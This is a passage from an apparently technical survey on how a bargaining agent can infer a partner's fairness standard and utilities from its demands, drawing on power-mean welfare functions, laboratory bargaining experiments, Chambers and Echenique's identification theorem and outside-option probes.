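Between a short list and a single number lies a continuous family of standards. Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Social Welfare Functions*, study how to recover a policymaker's welfare function from past decisions, assuming that it is a power mean of people's utilities:

M_p(x, y) = ((xᵖ + yᵖ)/2)^(1/p)

In the power-mean family of welfare functions, p = 1 gives the utilitarian standard, the limit p = 0 gives the Nash solution, and the limit as p goes to minus infinity gives the egalitarian solution. The number of examples needed to learn a policymaker's standard from this family provably grows only polynomially, even with noisy judgements, and even if the learner sees only which of two outcomes the policymaker ranked higher. In the computing example, a demand of 62 hours fits p = −2.4. The family does not contain the Kalai–Smorodinsky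 solution, which depends on each party's best attainable gain as well as on the gains themselves. In this one problem, A would mistake a B that follows the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution for a B with p = 0.24, and would mispredict it as soon as B's limit changed.

### Inflated opening demands

So far B's demands have scattered evenly around the share it considers fair, but many negotiators open high and expect to come down. Suppose B's opening demand is on average 12 hours above its fair share. The predicted average openings under the three standards are then 56.4, 62 and 78.7 hours, and B's demand of 62 matches the prediction for the Nash standard.

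| Standard | B's fair share | Probability, demand at face value | Probability, opening inflated by 12 | Same, after B refuses 55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 50 | 0.305 | 0.475 | 0.457 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 44.4 | 0.134 | 0.407 | 0.157 |
| Egalitarian | 66.7 | 0.561 | 0.118 | 0.386 |

The model of opening tactics therefore determines both which standard A considers most likely and what A should do. Suppose the talks end with simultaneous final claims, and B claims exactly its fair share. If A claims 33.3 hours, it gets them whichever standard B follows. If A claims 50, it gets them unless B is egalitarian. Claiming 50 is better on average if the probability that B is egalitarian is below one third. A should therefore claim 33.3 if it takes B's opening demand at face value, and 50 if it expects that demand to be inflated.

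More demands of the same kind do not help A identify B's standard. If B repeats 62 five times and A treats each demand as independent evidence, the probability that B is egalitarian rises to 0.95 if A takes the demands at face value and falls below 0.001 if A assumes they are inflated. A becomes nearly certain in both cases, and at least one of the two conclusions is wrong. Repeated demands are not independent if they share the same tactic, so A should either count them as little more than one observation or also infer the size of the inflation.

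Refusals partly solve this problem. After B turns down 55 hours, the egalitarian probability in the inflated model rises from 0.118 to 0.386, just over the threshold, and under both models A should now give way. B can also bluff by refusing, but this is riskier for B than inflating a demand if A might not repeat the offer.

A better remedy is to measure the inflation in a problem where the standards agree. If an hour were worth the same to both agents and each could use all 100, the Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian solutions would all give B 50 hours. If B opened at 62 in that problem, the extra 12 hours would be inflation, or at least demand beyond what these standards justify. Duffy, Lebeau and Puzzello took the same approach with people in *Bargaining Under Liquidity Constraints*. Buyers and sellers negotiated a quantity of goods and a payment. When buyers had plenty of money, the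 Nash solution and Kalai's proportional solution predicted the same deal, so the experimenters used these rounds to estimate each side's bargaining power and found it was equal. They then limited the buyers' money so that the two predictions differed. The deals fit the proportional solution better, which with equal bargaining power is the egalitarian one.

A will usually have few observations from which to infer B's standard. In the experiment in *On the empirical validity of axioms in unstructured bargaining* (Navarro and Veszteg, 2020), pairs who reached a deal averaged 3.5 offers and five messages. More generous first offers made a deal more likely. B's opening offer therefore affects the chance of agreement as well as A's beliefs, which gives B some reason not to inflate its opening demand too far.

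### Changing the problem to see what moves

A can learn more by changing the problem than by watching B repeat the same offer. Suppose 30 of the 100 hours are on hardware that B's software cannot run on, so B can use at most 70 hours instead of 80. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives B 100M/(100 + M) hours, where M is the most B can use, so B's share falls from 44.4 to 41.2 hours. B's Nash and egalitarian shares stay at 50 and 66.7 hours because both are still within the 70-hour limit. If B lowers its demand when its limit falls, it is probably following the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution.

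If B adds the same 12 hours to both of its demands, the difference between them doesn't change. But the shift is only 3.3 hours, so with a standard deviation of 10 hours, A would need about 75 demands under each limit before the shift was twice its standard error. A bigger cut helps only down to 66.7 hours, because below that an egalitarian B has to ask for less too. At a limit of 60, the Kalai–Smorodinsky share has fallen by 6.9 hours and the egalitarian share by 6.7. If A can also raise the limit, it should compare 66.7 with 100. The Kalai–Smorodinsky share rises from 40 to 50 hours between those limits, so eight demands under each are enough. If B is a software agent whose demands vary by only an hour or so, one demand under each of the original limits would be enough.

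Even knowing for certain whether B follows the Nash or the Kalai–Smorodinsky standard would help A little. Once A has ruled out the egalitarian standard, it can safely claim 50 hours, and raising the claim to 55.6 is worthwhile only if A is at least 90% sure that B follows Kalai–Smorodinsky. Distinguishing Nash from egalitarian is worth more to A, up to 16.7 hours, but requires a change in the value of an hour. If an hour became worth 1 to B instead of 0.5, for example because B's customers now paid double, B's egalitarian share would drop from 66.7 hours to 50, while its shares under the other two standards would not change. Three demands from B before the change and three after would be enough to detect a shift of that size.

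Some partners make the same offers until the bargaining problem changes in a way that separates them. A B that splits the hours equally claims 50, as does a B that follows Nash. *Scalable Opponent Strategy Estimation in Imperfect-Information Games* (2026) calls strategies observationally equivalent when no observation can separate them. A change in the disagreement point would separate these two. If A could get a utility of 20 without a deal, a Nash or Kalai–Smorodinsky B would claim 40 hours, a B that splits the hours equally would still claim 50, and an egalitarian B, which equalises gains over disagreement, would claim 53.3. A B that wanted equal final payoffs and ignored the disagreement point would still claim 66.7.

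Without such changes, A sees only what happens along one path of offers and replies. *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games* (2025) notes that even in sequential games without hidden information, a player does not learn what its opponent would have done at points the game never reached. If A never offered 55, for example, it does not know how B would have answered. In *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026), a robot addresses this by steering a shared task towards "Critical Decision Points", states where the person's next move reveals most about their goal, while it keeps a Bayesian estimate of the person's strategy. In bargaining, an offer between the shares that two standards prescribe similarly helps reveal which one B holds.

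A probe has to actually change what is possible. If A only announces that it will not give B more than 70 hours, the feasible set does not change, and B may treat the announcement as a threat. B also has reason to distrust a cut that would give A more hours if B followed the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution.

### What people do when standards disagree

Experimenters have run versions of these probes on people for half a century. In *Two-person bargaining*, Nydegger and Owen (1974) seated 30 pairs of male students face to face, ten pairs in each of three conditions. In the first condition, the pairs had a dollar to divide, and all ten split it equally. In the second, one player could receive at most 60 cents, which is the usable-maximum probe. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution predicts 37.5 cents for that player, but all ten pairs still split the dollar equally.

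In the last condition, the pairs divided 60 poker chips, each worth 2 cents to one player and 1 cent to the other, the same two-to-one ratio as in the computing example. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions both give each player 30 chips. All ten pairs instead chose the egalitarian division, giving 20 chips to the player who got 2 cents per chip and 40 to the other, so that each earned 40 cents. Nydegger and Owen concluded that people compare their payoffs whenever they can.

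Roth and Malouf found a similar pull, but only under certain conditions. In one game the prizes were $1.25 and $3.75, so equal expected earnings required a 75/25 split of the tickets. Players who knew both prizes reached about 67/33 on average, while players who knew only their own prize stayed close to 50/50. When the prizes were equal, capping one player at 60 tickets lowered that player's average share by about one ticket, whereas the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution predicts a drop of 12.5. Because the split depended on what players knew about the prizes, A's prior should depend on whether B knows what the hours are worth to A. If B does not, an equal split of the hours becomes more likely.

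In Nydegger and Owen's first two conditions, the equal split also gave the pair as much money as any other division, so fairness cost nothing in total. Galeotti, Montero and Poulsen (2018), in *Efficiency Versus Equality in Bargaining*, made it cost something. They had 112 people play 22 games in which pairs had two minutes to agree on one of two or three fixed contracts. In four of the games the players could choose between 120 and 40 points, 40 and 120, or an equal contract that became steadily worse:

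| Equal contract | Pairs that chose it | Nash prediction | Kalai–Smorodinsky prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80, 80 | 95% | equal | equal |
| 70, 70 | 83% | equal | equal |
| 60, 60 | 79% | unequal | equal |
| 50, 50 | 46% | unequal | equal |

The predictions assume that players care only about their own points. Neither solution produces the gradual decline, which looks more like the result of mixed preferences in the population. In the computing example, the egalitarian division gives up a third of the highest possible total, which is between the 25% and 37.5% that the equal contract gave up in the last two games. If A's partners there behave like human bargainers, A should expect many of them to be egalitarian, but far from all.

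Galeotti and colleagues also found that pairs chose the equal contract more often when it lay between two unequal ones. When the options were 50 points each or a single unequal contract of 40 and 120, 32% of pairs chose equality. Adding the mirror-image contract raised this to 46%. The increase violates independence of irrelevant alternatives, and it means that a partner who likes compromises can look egalitarian in one problem and not in the next. According to the chat logs, many pairs who settled on an unequal contract in the three-contract games had played rock-paper-scissors for it, so an agent that sees only the final deal of 120 and 40 could mistake the result of a fair lottery for a victory by one side.

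Navarro and Veszteg make the broadest comparison. Their 210 participants, in Paris and Tokyo, divided 150 virtual hens in up to 12 situations that differed in the number of eggs a hen laid for each player, in taxes, and in how many hens each player would keep without a deal. Participants could chat freely, and each round lasted at most five minutes. Navarro and Veszteg compared the deals with six bargaining solutions. Equal division gives both players the same final payoff, regardless of what each would get without a deal. The deal-me-out solution does the same unless one player would then get less than without a deal. In that case, that player gets their no-deal payoff and the partner gets the rest.

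| Solution | Deals that matched it | Average distance from deals |
|---|---|---|
| Equal division | 45.5% | 20.6 |
| Deal-me-out | 43.0% | 11.7 |
| Nash | 27.7% | 17.3 |
| Egalitarian | 24.4% | 15.2 |
| Proportional to disagreement payoffs | 19.3% | 23.0 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 12.7% | 17.3 |

The percentages add up to more than 100 because the solutions sometimes coincide. Equal division was the most frequent agreement, but it ranked second to last by distance because it is far from the actual agreements when disagreement payoffs are very unequal. In two situations where an equal split required the stronger player to give up 17% of their disagreement payoff, 32% of deals were equal. When it required giving up 44%, about 19% of deals were equal, and at 62%, none were. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions did poorly on both measures compared with deal-me-out. Anbarci and Feltovich (2017)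 likewise found in *The effects of bargaining institution and the 50–50 norm* that people respond too little to their bargaining position, even when they have earned it.

These results suggest that A's list should include equal division and deal-me-out when its partner is a person. In the computing example, both coincide with the egalitarian solution because disagreement gives each side 0. A could scale the match rates for equal division, Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky to sum to 1, which gives a rough prior of 0.53, 0.32 and 0.15. With this prior, the demand of 62 hours gives the egalitarian division a probability of 0.72 if A takes the demand at face value. If the demand is inflated by 12 hours, that probability falls to 0.23, and Nash has 0.55. The prior affects these probabilities, but A must still judge whether its partner has inflated the demand. The prior also comes from students playing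 for small sums, whereas an AI agent's standard may come from its developer's choice of objective.

### Bayesian norm learning in Markov games

In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan built agents that infer norms from other agents' behavior. The agents collect apples and clean a river in a grid world. A norm is a rule such as a ban on taking apples from someone else's territory or a duty to clean the river once it is 30% polluted. A newcomer watches three experienced agents and considers 68 candidate norms.

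For each candidate norm ν, the newcomer calculates how likely the observed action a would be in state s if ν were the only norm in force. It assumes a Boltzmann distribution, so the probability of an action is proportional to exp(Q^ν(s, a)). Q^ν is the long-run reward that an agent obeying ν can expect after taking the action, including a penalty for breaking the norm. Violations have low Q-values and are therefore unlikely. If the others keep walking around a patch of apples that they could have eaten, a ban on those apples becomes more probable. The newcomer updates the probability of each norm separately, because 68 norms have too many combinations to consider.

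The newcomer learned most of the five norms in force in under 300 steps, while earlier methods without a model of the environment took millions. By the end of an episode it had found 83% of the norms in force, but only 32% of the norms it had accepted were in force. It accepted false norms partly because it updated its belief in each norm separately, so evidence for one norm also counted towards every norm that overlapped with it. It also tended to reject the norm that farmers must pay their cleaners, which was in force, because farmers often failed to catch up with the cleaner they owed.

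A designer has to change several parts of this method to use it for bargaining. An agent can obey a ban on stealing apples and a duty to clean the river at once, but fairness standards are mutually exclusive. If A tested each standard separately against the catch-all, starting from even odds, the demand of 62 would give probabilities of 0.74 for egalitarian, 0.61 for Nash and 0.41 for Kalai–Smorodinsky. These add up to 1.76, and an agent that acted on every standard above 0.6 would have to claim both 33.3 and 50 hours. With only a handful of standards, A can update their probabilities jointly, as in the earlier calculation.

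The action model also needs values to replace the Q-values, and a natural choice is the score that B's standard gives each division. The Nash score is the product of the two gains, the egalitarian score is the smaller gain, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky score is the smaller of the two gains, each as a fraction of the most that party could gain. These scores have different units, with the Nash score peaking at 1,250 and the egalitarian score at 33.3, so A can divide each score by its peak and multiply by a precision parameter β. With β at 10, the demands of a B that follows Nash have a standard deviation of about 11 hours, because the product changes little near its peak. An egalitarian B's demands vary less and are lopsided, thinning out twice as fast above 66.7 hours as below. After a demand of 62 hours, A now assigns a probability of 0.27 to Nash, 0.06 to Kalai–Smorodinsky and 0.67 to egalitarian.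 The model needs another term for inflated opening demands, because a B that opens high is not choosing the division it thinks best.

Finally, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's agents assume that everyone shares the same norms and that the others already know them. This lets a newcomer pool evidence from the whole group. That assumption is false when A and a partner hold different standards, so A needs a separate belief about each partner. A also has only a few offers to learn from, rather than 300 steps of three agents' behaviour.

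### Recognising strategies from play

Recent work on opponent modelling suggests how accurate such inference can be. Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, trained classifiers to recognise four standard strategies in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, including tit-for-tat and constant defection. With 5% of moves altered at random, the best classifier, a neural network that reads moves in sequence, was right about 94% of the time. When they applied it to real agents, they kept only labels with a probability above 0.9, and noted that short histories often fit several strategies. That cutoff suits researchers who want reliable labels, but a negotiator has to claim something even when unsure of its partner's standard. For A in the computing example, the relevant cutoff is one third.

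A fixed list of standards works well if it can represent the partner's behaviour. *Scalable Opponent Strategy Estimation in Imperfect-Information Games* models an opponent as a mixture of strategies from a library, such as negotiation tactics. For opponents that such a mixture can represent, the method came within 0.01 of the best normalised score after about as many plays as the opponent has distinct decision situations. Methods without a library did worse even with 100 times as many plays. The library method's convergence guarantee applies only to opponents that the library can represent. Assuming that B mixes standards is slightly different from being uncertain which single standard B uses. If B is egalitarian half the time and Nash-following the other half, A's probability for either standard will never reach 1, so A should not wait for certainty.

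Other methods estimate parameters instead of choosing from a list. In *Bayesian tit-for-tat fosters cooperation in evolutionary stochastic games* (2025), a player infers round by round how likely its opponent is to cooperate in each situation, and uses the estimate to choose its next move. Like the single fairness number, this estimate describes B's habits in one game but doesn't give a reason for them that A could apply in another game.

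Partners can also change. The agents in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) draw one label for the opponent's strategy from their current beliefs each round, simulate how their own candidate strategies would do against it, and play the best one. They are instructed to favour the most recent consistent behaviour if the opponent seems to have switched. Drawing a label keeps an agent from settling too early on one explanation. But with the face-value posteriors, A would claim 33.3 hours in 56% of rounds and 50 or more in the rest, and B would have trouble working out what A wanted. A can avoid this by making the claim that does best against the whole posterior.

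An agent that recognises its partner's strategy does not necessarily cooperate. Albarracin, Pae and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment*, gave agents in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma a Bayesian model of their opponent's reciprocity and concern for others. Agents that put no weight on the opponent's payoff mostly kept defecting, with or without the model. In bargaining, by contrast, even a purely selfish A has a reason to make a claim compatible with B's, because incompatible claims leave both with nothing. Once A is confident that B is egalitarian and will not lower its claim, A gains by lowering its own to 33.3 hours. If the same A knew that B followed the Kalai–Smorodinsky standard, it would claim 55.6 hours instead of 50.

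## Telling a partner's standard apart from its utilities

The earlier calculations, like amTFT(W), assumed that A knows what an hour is worth to each side. Without that knowledge, A has to infer both the partner's fairness standard and the utilities from each demand. The division a standard selects depends on the utilities, so two different standards may select the same division when combined with different utilities.

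### Three explanations for 66.7 hours

B could demand 66.7 of the 100 hours under any of three standards, depending on the utilities. If both utilities are linear in hours, as they have been so far, the demand implies that B is egalitarian. But B could also follow the Nash solution and believe that A's utility is √x, where x is A's hours, perhaps because A runs its most valuable jobs first. If B's own utility is linear, the Nash product is √x · (100 − x). Its derivative is zero where 100 − x = 2x, so A again gets 33.3 hours. A utilitarian B could make the same demand if A's utility is √x and B's is √(2h), where h is B's hours, because the sum is highest when B gets twice as many hours as A.

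A knows its own utility, but B's demand depends on what B believes A's utility is. If A is unsure of that belief or of B's utility, it may be unable to tell which standard B is using. For example, a demand of 33.3 hours is egalitarian if an hour is worth 2 to B and 1 to A, but it is also the Nash demand if A's utility is linear and B's is √h. A developer who labels past negotiations by standard to train an agent may know neither side's utility.

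Economists have the same difficulty when they test bargaining theories on wage deals or household budgets. Chiappori, Donni and Komunjer (2011), in *Learning From a Piece of Pie*, point out that the traditional test of the Nash solution assumes linear utilities, so a negative result may only show that this assumption is wrong. Similarly, a demand of 66.7 hours is evidence against the Nash solution combined with linear utilities, but not against the Nash solution itself.

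### Probing with outside options

A cannot separate the three explanations by watching B repeat its demand or by changing the total. With 60 hours to divide, all three give A 20 hours and B 40. They give the same two-to-one split for any total up to 120 hours, where B reaches its 80-hour limit.

Outside options are more useful. Suppose one agent can get 20 hours from another provider if the talks fail, and values them exactly as it would value 20 hours from the deal. The three explanations then predict these divisions (A/B):

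| B's standard | A's utility | B's utility | No outside option | B has 20 hours | A has 20 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian | x | h/2 | 33.3/66.7 | 26.7/73.3 | 46.7/53.3 |
| Nash | √x | h | 33.3/66.7 | 26.7/73.3 | 55.6/44.4 |
| Utilitarian | √x | √(2h) | 33.3/66.7 | 33.3/66.7 | 33.3/66.7 |

The utilitarian division never changes, because that standard ignores the disagreement point. Giving B an outside option therefore distinguishes the utilitarian explanation from the other two, but only an outside option for A distinguishes those two from each other.

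The formulas show why. Let y be the total and d_A and d_B the hours each agent could get elsewhere. A's egalitarian share is

(y + 2d_A − d_B) / 3

and its Nash share, which Chiappori and colleagues give for exactly this pair of utilities, is

y/3 + 2d_A/9 − d_B/3 + (2/9) · √(d_A · (d_A + 3y − 3d_B))

When d_A is 0, both reduce to (y − d_B)/3. The two explanations differ over A's utility, and A's outside option can separate them because its value relative to a deal depends on the shape of that utility. With linear utility, 20 hours are worth 60% as much to A as 33.3 hours. With square-root utility they are worth 77% as much, so A has less to lose if the talks fail, and the Nash solution therefore gives it a better deal. If the doubt were about B's utility, as with the demand for 33.3 hours, B's outside option would help separate the explanations, but A's would not.

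An outside option of 20 hours puts the two predictions 8.9 hours apart, which is almost the largest gap that any outside option would produce. Even an outside option of 5 hours puts them 6.5 hours apart. With the standard deviation of 10 hours used earlier, A needs about ten demands before the change and ten after it for the 8.9-hour gap to be twice its standard error.

### Why three theories can fit the same data

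The overlap between the three explanations is an example of a more general problem. Chambers and Echenique (2014), in *On the consistency of data with bargaining theories*, asked what an observer can learn from a finite record of how parties divided various sums of money, if the observer knows only that the parties' utilities are increasing and concave. Concave means each extra unit is worth no more than the one before.

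They call a record co-monotonic if all shares rise and fall together. Formally, if party i gets less in observation k than in observation l, then so does every other party j, and a party gets nothing only when everyone does. Their theorem covers cases where the disagreement point is the same in every observation and gives every party 0. It states that the following are equivalent:

1. The record is co-monotonic.
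2. Some utilities make every observed division the one that maximises the sum of g(uᵢ(xᵢ)), where g is any given increasing, smooth, concave function.
3. Some utilities make every observed division egalitarian.

In the second statement, g(u) = u gives the utilitarian standard and g(u) = log u gives the Nash solution, since maximising a sum of logarithms is the same as maximising a product. A record therefore fits either all three standards or none. It cannot be used to infer bargaining power either, because versions of the rules that weight one party's utility more heavily also fit all co-monotonic records and no others.

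One direction of the proof is short. At a utilitarian optimum, an extra unit is worth the same to every party. If the total grows, at least one party gets more, and an extra unit becomes worth less to that party. It must then become worth less to every party, so they all get more. The argument for the Nash solution is similar. The egalitarian standard always gives all parties equal utility, so if one party's utility rises, all of them rise.

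For the other direction, Chambers and Echenique construct utilities under which, at every observed division, all parties have the same utility and an extra unit is worth the same to each. Suppose A and B divided 60 hours as 20/40 and 90 hours as 30/60. Let an extra hour be worth 1 to each agent at the larger division and 3 at the smaller one. Between the two divisions A gains 10 hours, each worth between 1 and 3, so its utility can rise by 10 to 30. B gains 20 hours, so its utility can rise by 20 to 60. Both utilities can therefore rise by 25. Below the smaller division, hours can be worth as much as necessary, so both agents can have a utility of 150 at 20/40 and 175 at 30/60. If the ranges did not overlap, a higher value for an extra hour at the smaller division would make them overlap. The same step works for any number of observations, starting from the largest.

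These utilities fit all three standards. Because an extra hour is worth the same to both agents, no other division of the same total has a higher sum of utilities. For a given sum, the product and the smaller utility are both highest when the two utilities are equal, as they are here, so no other division does better by the Nash or the egalitarian standard either. Even an observer who knew that these were the true utilities could not tell which standard the agents had used.

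Using a single pair of utilities for all three standards depends on the record being finite. If A saw B's demand at every possible total, a pair that fit two of the standards would have to be equal and equally steep at every total, so both shares would have to grow at the same rate. In the computing example, B's share grows twice as fast as A's, so the three explanations in the table, which agree at every total up to 120, need three different pairs of utilities.

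The theorem has several other conditions:

- The parties divide a single resource completely, and each cares only about its own share.
- Utilities stay the same from one observation to the next.
- Utilities are strictly concave and smooth, and the first sliver of the resource is worth infinitely much per unit.

Without the last condition, infinite value at zero, the egalitarian standard no longer fits exactly the same records as the others. With linear utilities, the utilitarian standard can fit any record, because if an hour is worth the same to both sides, every division gives the same sum of utilities. The computing example illustrates the theorem but does not meet its conditions, since two of its three explanations use linear utilities. B's 80-hour limit also breaks co-monotonicity, because above a total of 120 hours only A's share keeps growing.

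The theorem does not cover the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, and it does not rule out identifying a standard when utilities are known. Chambers and Echenique note that when utilities are observed, each of the three theories makes predictions that the others do not.

### What varying disagreement points adds

When the disagreement point changes between observations, the three theories need separate tests. The test for the utilitarian standard is still co-monotonicity, provided that every party gets more than its outside option. If the total stays at 100 and B raises its demand from 66.7 to 73.3 because it has found another provider, A's share falls while B's rises. This is inconsistent with a utilitarian B, whatever strictly concave utilities the parties have.

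The egalitarian test compares the intervals over which the parties gain, to see whether their utility gains could be equal. Suppose agents A and B divide the hours 30/70 when neither has an outside option, and 40/60 when B could get 10 hours elsewhere. A gains more in the second division. B gains less, because its second gain, from 10 hours to 60, lies entirely inside its first, from 0 to 70. A's and B's gains therefore cannot have been equal both times, whatever their utilities. If the parties are also known to share one concave utility function, a single division can be enough to reject the egalitarian theory. In an example from Chambers and Echenique, one party goes from 0 to 2 units and the other from 2 to 3. The first party gains more units, and each is worth at least as much as the unit the other party gains, so the gains cannot be equal.

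For the Nash solution, the value of an extra unit to a party divided by that party's total gain must be the same for all parties in each observation. Checking whether any concave utilities satisfy this means solving a system of polynomial equations and inequalities, which is harder than the other two tests.

A record can still pass more than one of these tests. Suppose A now has its outside option of 20 hours and B's demand falls to 44.4, as the Nash explanation predicts. An egalitarian B would make the same demand if it believed that each of A's hours was worth 1 up to 33.3 hours and only 0.4 after that. A's utility from 55.6 hours would then be 42.2, a gain of 22.2 over its outside option, and B's gain from 44.4 hours is also 22.2. This egalitarian explanation fits all three Nash predictions in the table. Similarly, some concave utility for A would make the egalitarian demands of 66.7 and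 then 53.3 consistent with the Nash standard.

A would need another change to separate the new pair of explanations. If the total rose to 120 hours with no outside options, B would demand 80 hours under the Nash standard and 75.6 under the egalitarian one. Changing the total would not have separated the original pair. Probes can rule out particular combinations of standard and utilities, but if the utilities could take any form, A cannot count on a few probes to isolate a standard.

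### Other tests and what they assume

Other economists have studied whether data can refute the Nash solution. Their results depend mainly on what they know about the disagreement point, which is the utility each party would get without a deal. If they know nothing about it, the Nash solution fits any observed division. Chiappori and colleagues prove this by setting each party's no-deal utility equal to the utility it received. The observed division is then the only one that leaves nobody worse off than they would be without a deal, so the Nash solution must select it. The same argument works for any rule that guarantees each party at least its no-deal utility.

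Two restrictions make the theory testable again. No-deal utilities must not depend on the size of the pie, and each party must have some characteristic that affects only its own utilities. The Nash solution then requires, among other things, that both shares grow with the pie. The egalitarian and utilitarian standards imply the same requirements, so the test cannot separate the three even if the observer sees the division at every possible size of the pie. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution falls outside this family.

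Chiappori and colleagues also consider an observer who assumes that the parties follow the Nash solution. The observer can then work out both parties' utilities from the divisions, up to the choice of zero and unit, if it already knows one party's utility or if each party has an outside payment that matters only when the talks fail. An employer's utility could plausibly be known if it simply maximises profit. Knowing either the standard or the utilities can therefore help A learn the other, but A has no such starting point if it knows neither.

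Carvajal and González (2014), in *On refutability of the Nash bargaining solution*, develop tests of the solution under several assumptions about disagreement. According to the version in González Gómez's thesis, *Three essays on Bargaining* (2012), a single observation can never refute the Nash solution, even if the analyst knows both parties' no-deal utilities. If the analyst knows only one party's no-deal utilities, no number of observations can refute it. The solution becomes refutable if the analyst can assume that no-deal utilities stay constant, or knows the income each party would have without a deal. For example, the Nash solution cannot explain a case where the total to be divided and A's no-deal utility both rise, B's no-deal utility falls, and A still ends up with less.

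Cherchye, Demuynck and De Rock (2011), in *Nash bargained consumption decisions*, ran such a test in the laboratory. Students first chose individually how much of a snack and a drink they wanted at nine combinations of prices and budgets. Randomly matched pairs then divided a joint budget at the same prices, with ten extra tokens as a reason to agree. If a pair failed to agree, each student kept their earlier individual choice, so the experimenters knew the disagreement point. The analysis covers only the 48 of 58 pairs that agreed every time.

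Between 25% and 27% of the 48 pairs fit the Nash solution exactly. The figure is a range because the exact test is hard to compute, so Cherchye and colleagues used two simpler tests to bound its result. When they allowed for errors of about 10% in the quantities, 92% of pairs passed, while the test rejected at least 96% of randomly generated choices. At the same tolerance, 96% of pairs passed a weaker test that requires only efficiency, but that test rejected only 44% of random choices. The result is good evidence that the Nash solution describes these pairs, but it isn't evidence against the egalitarian or Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions, which Cherchye and colleagues left for later work.

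### What A can do about it

A can vary the outside options, as in the table, but only if it can change what would really happen without a deal and B knows about the change. Changing what the agents bargain over may be easier. Suppose they bargain over the probability p that A wins a fixed block of 80 hours, with B winning it otherwise. Each agent's expected utility is then proportional to its chance of winning, however it values individual hours. The Nash solution gives each agent a one-half chance, whereas an egalitarian B that values the block at 40, when A values it at 80, would demand a two-thirds chance. The two explanations for the original demand therefore predict different demands here, without any outside option. Roth and Malouf's lottery tickets work on the same principle. The method assumes that both agents maximise expected utility, which is easier to defend for some software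 agents than for people.

The second option is to use evidence about B's utility from outside the negotiation. B's purchases from other providers show roughly what an hour is worth to it and how quickly that value falls as B buys more. A could instead use its own utility as a stand-in for B's, but this is less reliable. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) trains agents to estimate other agents' rewards this way. Each agent learns a model of its own reward and applies it to what it sees the others do. This recovers the others' rewards if all agents have the same reward function. Otherwise, it shows only what the agent itself would have earned in their place. In the computing example, A would conclude that an hour is worth 1 to B. A would then calculate B's egalitarian share as 50 hours, the same as its Nash share, and B's honest egalitarian demand for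 66.7 hours would look greedy.

A third option is for A to keep a joint posterior, a probability for every combination of standard and utilities. Take three combinations with equal priors: egalitarian with linear utilities, Nash with √x for A, and Nash with linear utilities. If B demands 66.7 hours and its demands have a standard deviation of 10, the probabilities become 0.44, 0.44 and 0.11. More demands in the same problem can eliminate the third combination, but the first two stay equally likely because they predict the same demands. Any difference between them would come from A's prior. Suppose A then gains an outside option of 20 hours, so that the combinations predict demands of 53.3, 44.4 and 40 hours. If B demands 46, the probabilities change to 0.39, 0.50 and 0.11. If A assumed the utilities and kept probabilities only for the standards, those probabilities would not show how much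 of this uncertainty is about utilities.

Finally, A can predict B's demand without explaining it. If the next negotiation is over the same 100 hours, A should claim 33.3 whether B is egalitarian or follows Nash with a mistaken view of A. Both explanations also give B two thirds of any other total up to 120 hours. An agent that deals repeatedly with one partner in one kind of problem may never need to know which explanation is right.

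The shortcut fails when a change in circumstances makes the explanations predict different splits. Suppose A has learned only that B asks for two thirds of the hours, and then gains the outside option of 20. By still claiming 33.3 hours, A would give up 13.3 hours if B is egalitarian and 22.2 if B follows Nash. B would accept a claim of 46.7 under either standard. B would accept 55.6 only if it follows Nash, and otherwise A gets only its 20 outside hours. If A values all hours equally, the higher claim is worthwhile only if the probability that B follows Nash is at least 0.75. In the joint posterior above, the two Nash combinations add up to 0.61, so A should claim 46.7.

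A can therefore wait to work out B's standard until two reasonably likely explanations of B's demands would lead A to make different claims. It should still record the totals, limits and outside options behind each demand, because an average of past demands wouldn't help A tell those explanations apart.

### The incentive to misstate utilities

A could also ask B about its utility, but B can gain by lying, and the best lie depends on the standard. Under the egalitarian standard, B benefits from understating what an hour is worth to it. If it reports 0.25 instead of 0.5, its share rises from 66.7 hours to 80. Under the utilitarian standard, B should exaggerate, since reporting any value above 1 per hour gets it 80 hours instead of none. Neither lie changes the Nash or Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, because both solutions are scale invariant.

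The Nash solution is vulnerable to lies about curvature instead. If A's utility is √x, A gets 33.3 hours by reporting it honestly and 50 by reporting a linear utility. Crawford and Varian (1979), in *Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining*, showed that when two parties divide a single good and can report only concave utilities, each does best to report a linear one whatever the other reports. The good is then divided equally. Since both parties would report linear utilities regardless of their true ones, A would learn nothing from the reports. Sobel (1981), in *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem*, analyses the corresponding game for several goods, in which a bargaining solution determines the outcome from the utility functions the parties choose to report.

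Limiting what the parties can report does not remove the problem. *Random Assignment Under Bi-Valued Utilities* (2020) proves that when agents share out items and can value each item only at 0 or 1, an agent can still sometimes do better under the Nash solution by lying.

Misstated utilities can also make a demand look as if it came from a fair standard. Suppose an hour is really worth 1 to B. An honest egalitarian B would ask for 50 hours, but B could report that an hour is worth 0.5, declare itself egalitarian, and ask for 66.7. Its statements and demand would then match those of the honest egalitarian partner in the original example. Outside options for A would not expose the lie if B kept calculating its demands from the false value. B's purchases elsewhere might expose it, because paying another provider the full value of 1 for an hour would contradict the reported 0.5.

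## Training agents to adapt to unfamiliar partners

An agent could also learn to adapt through training, as Stastny and colleagues hoped, instead of following hand-written rules. Two research programmes, ad hoc teamwork and zero-shot coordination, train agents to work with partners they have never met. Both mostly study games in which the players share one reward, so a developer of bargaining agents can borrow their methods but must handle conflicting interests separately.

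### Two ways to prepare for a stranger

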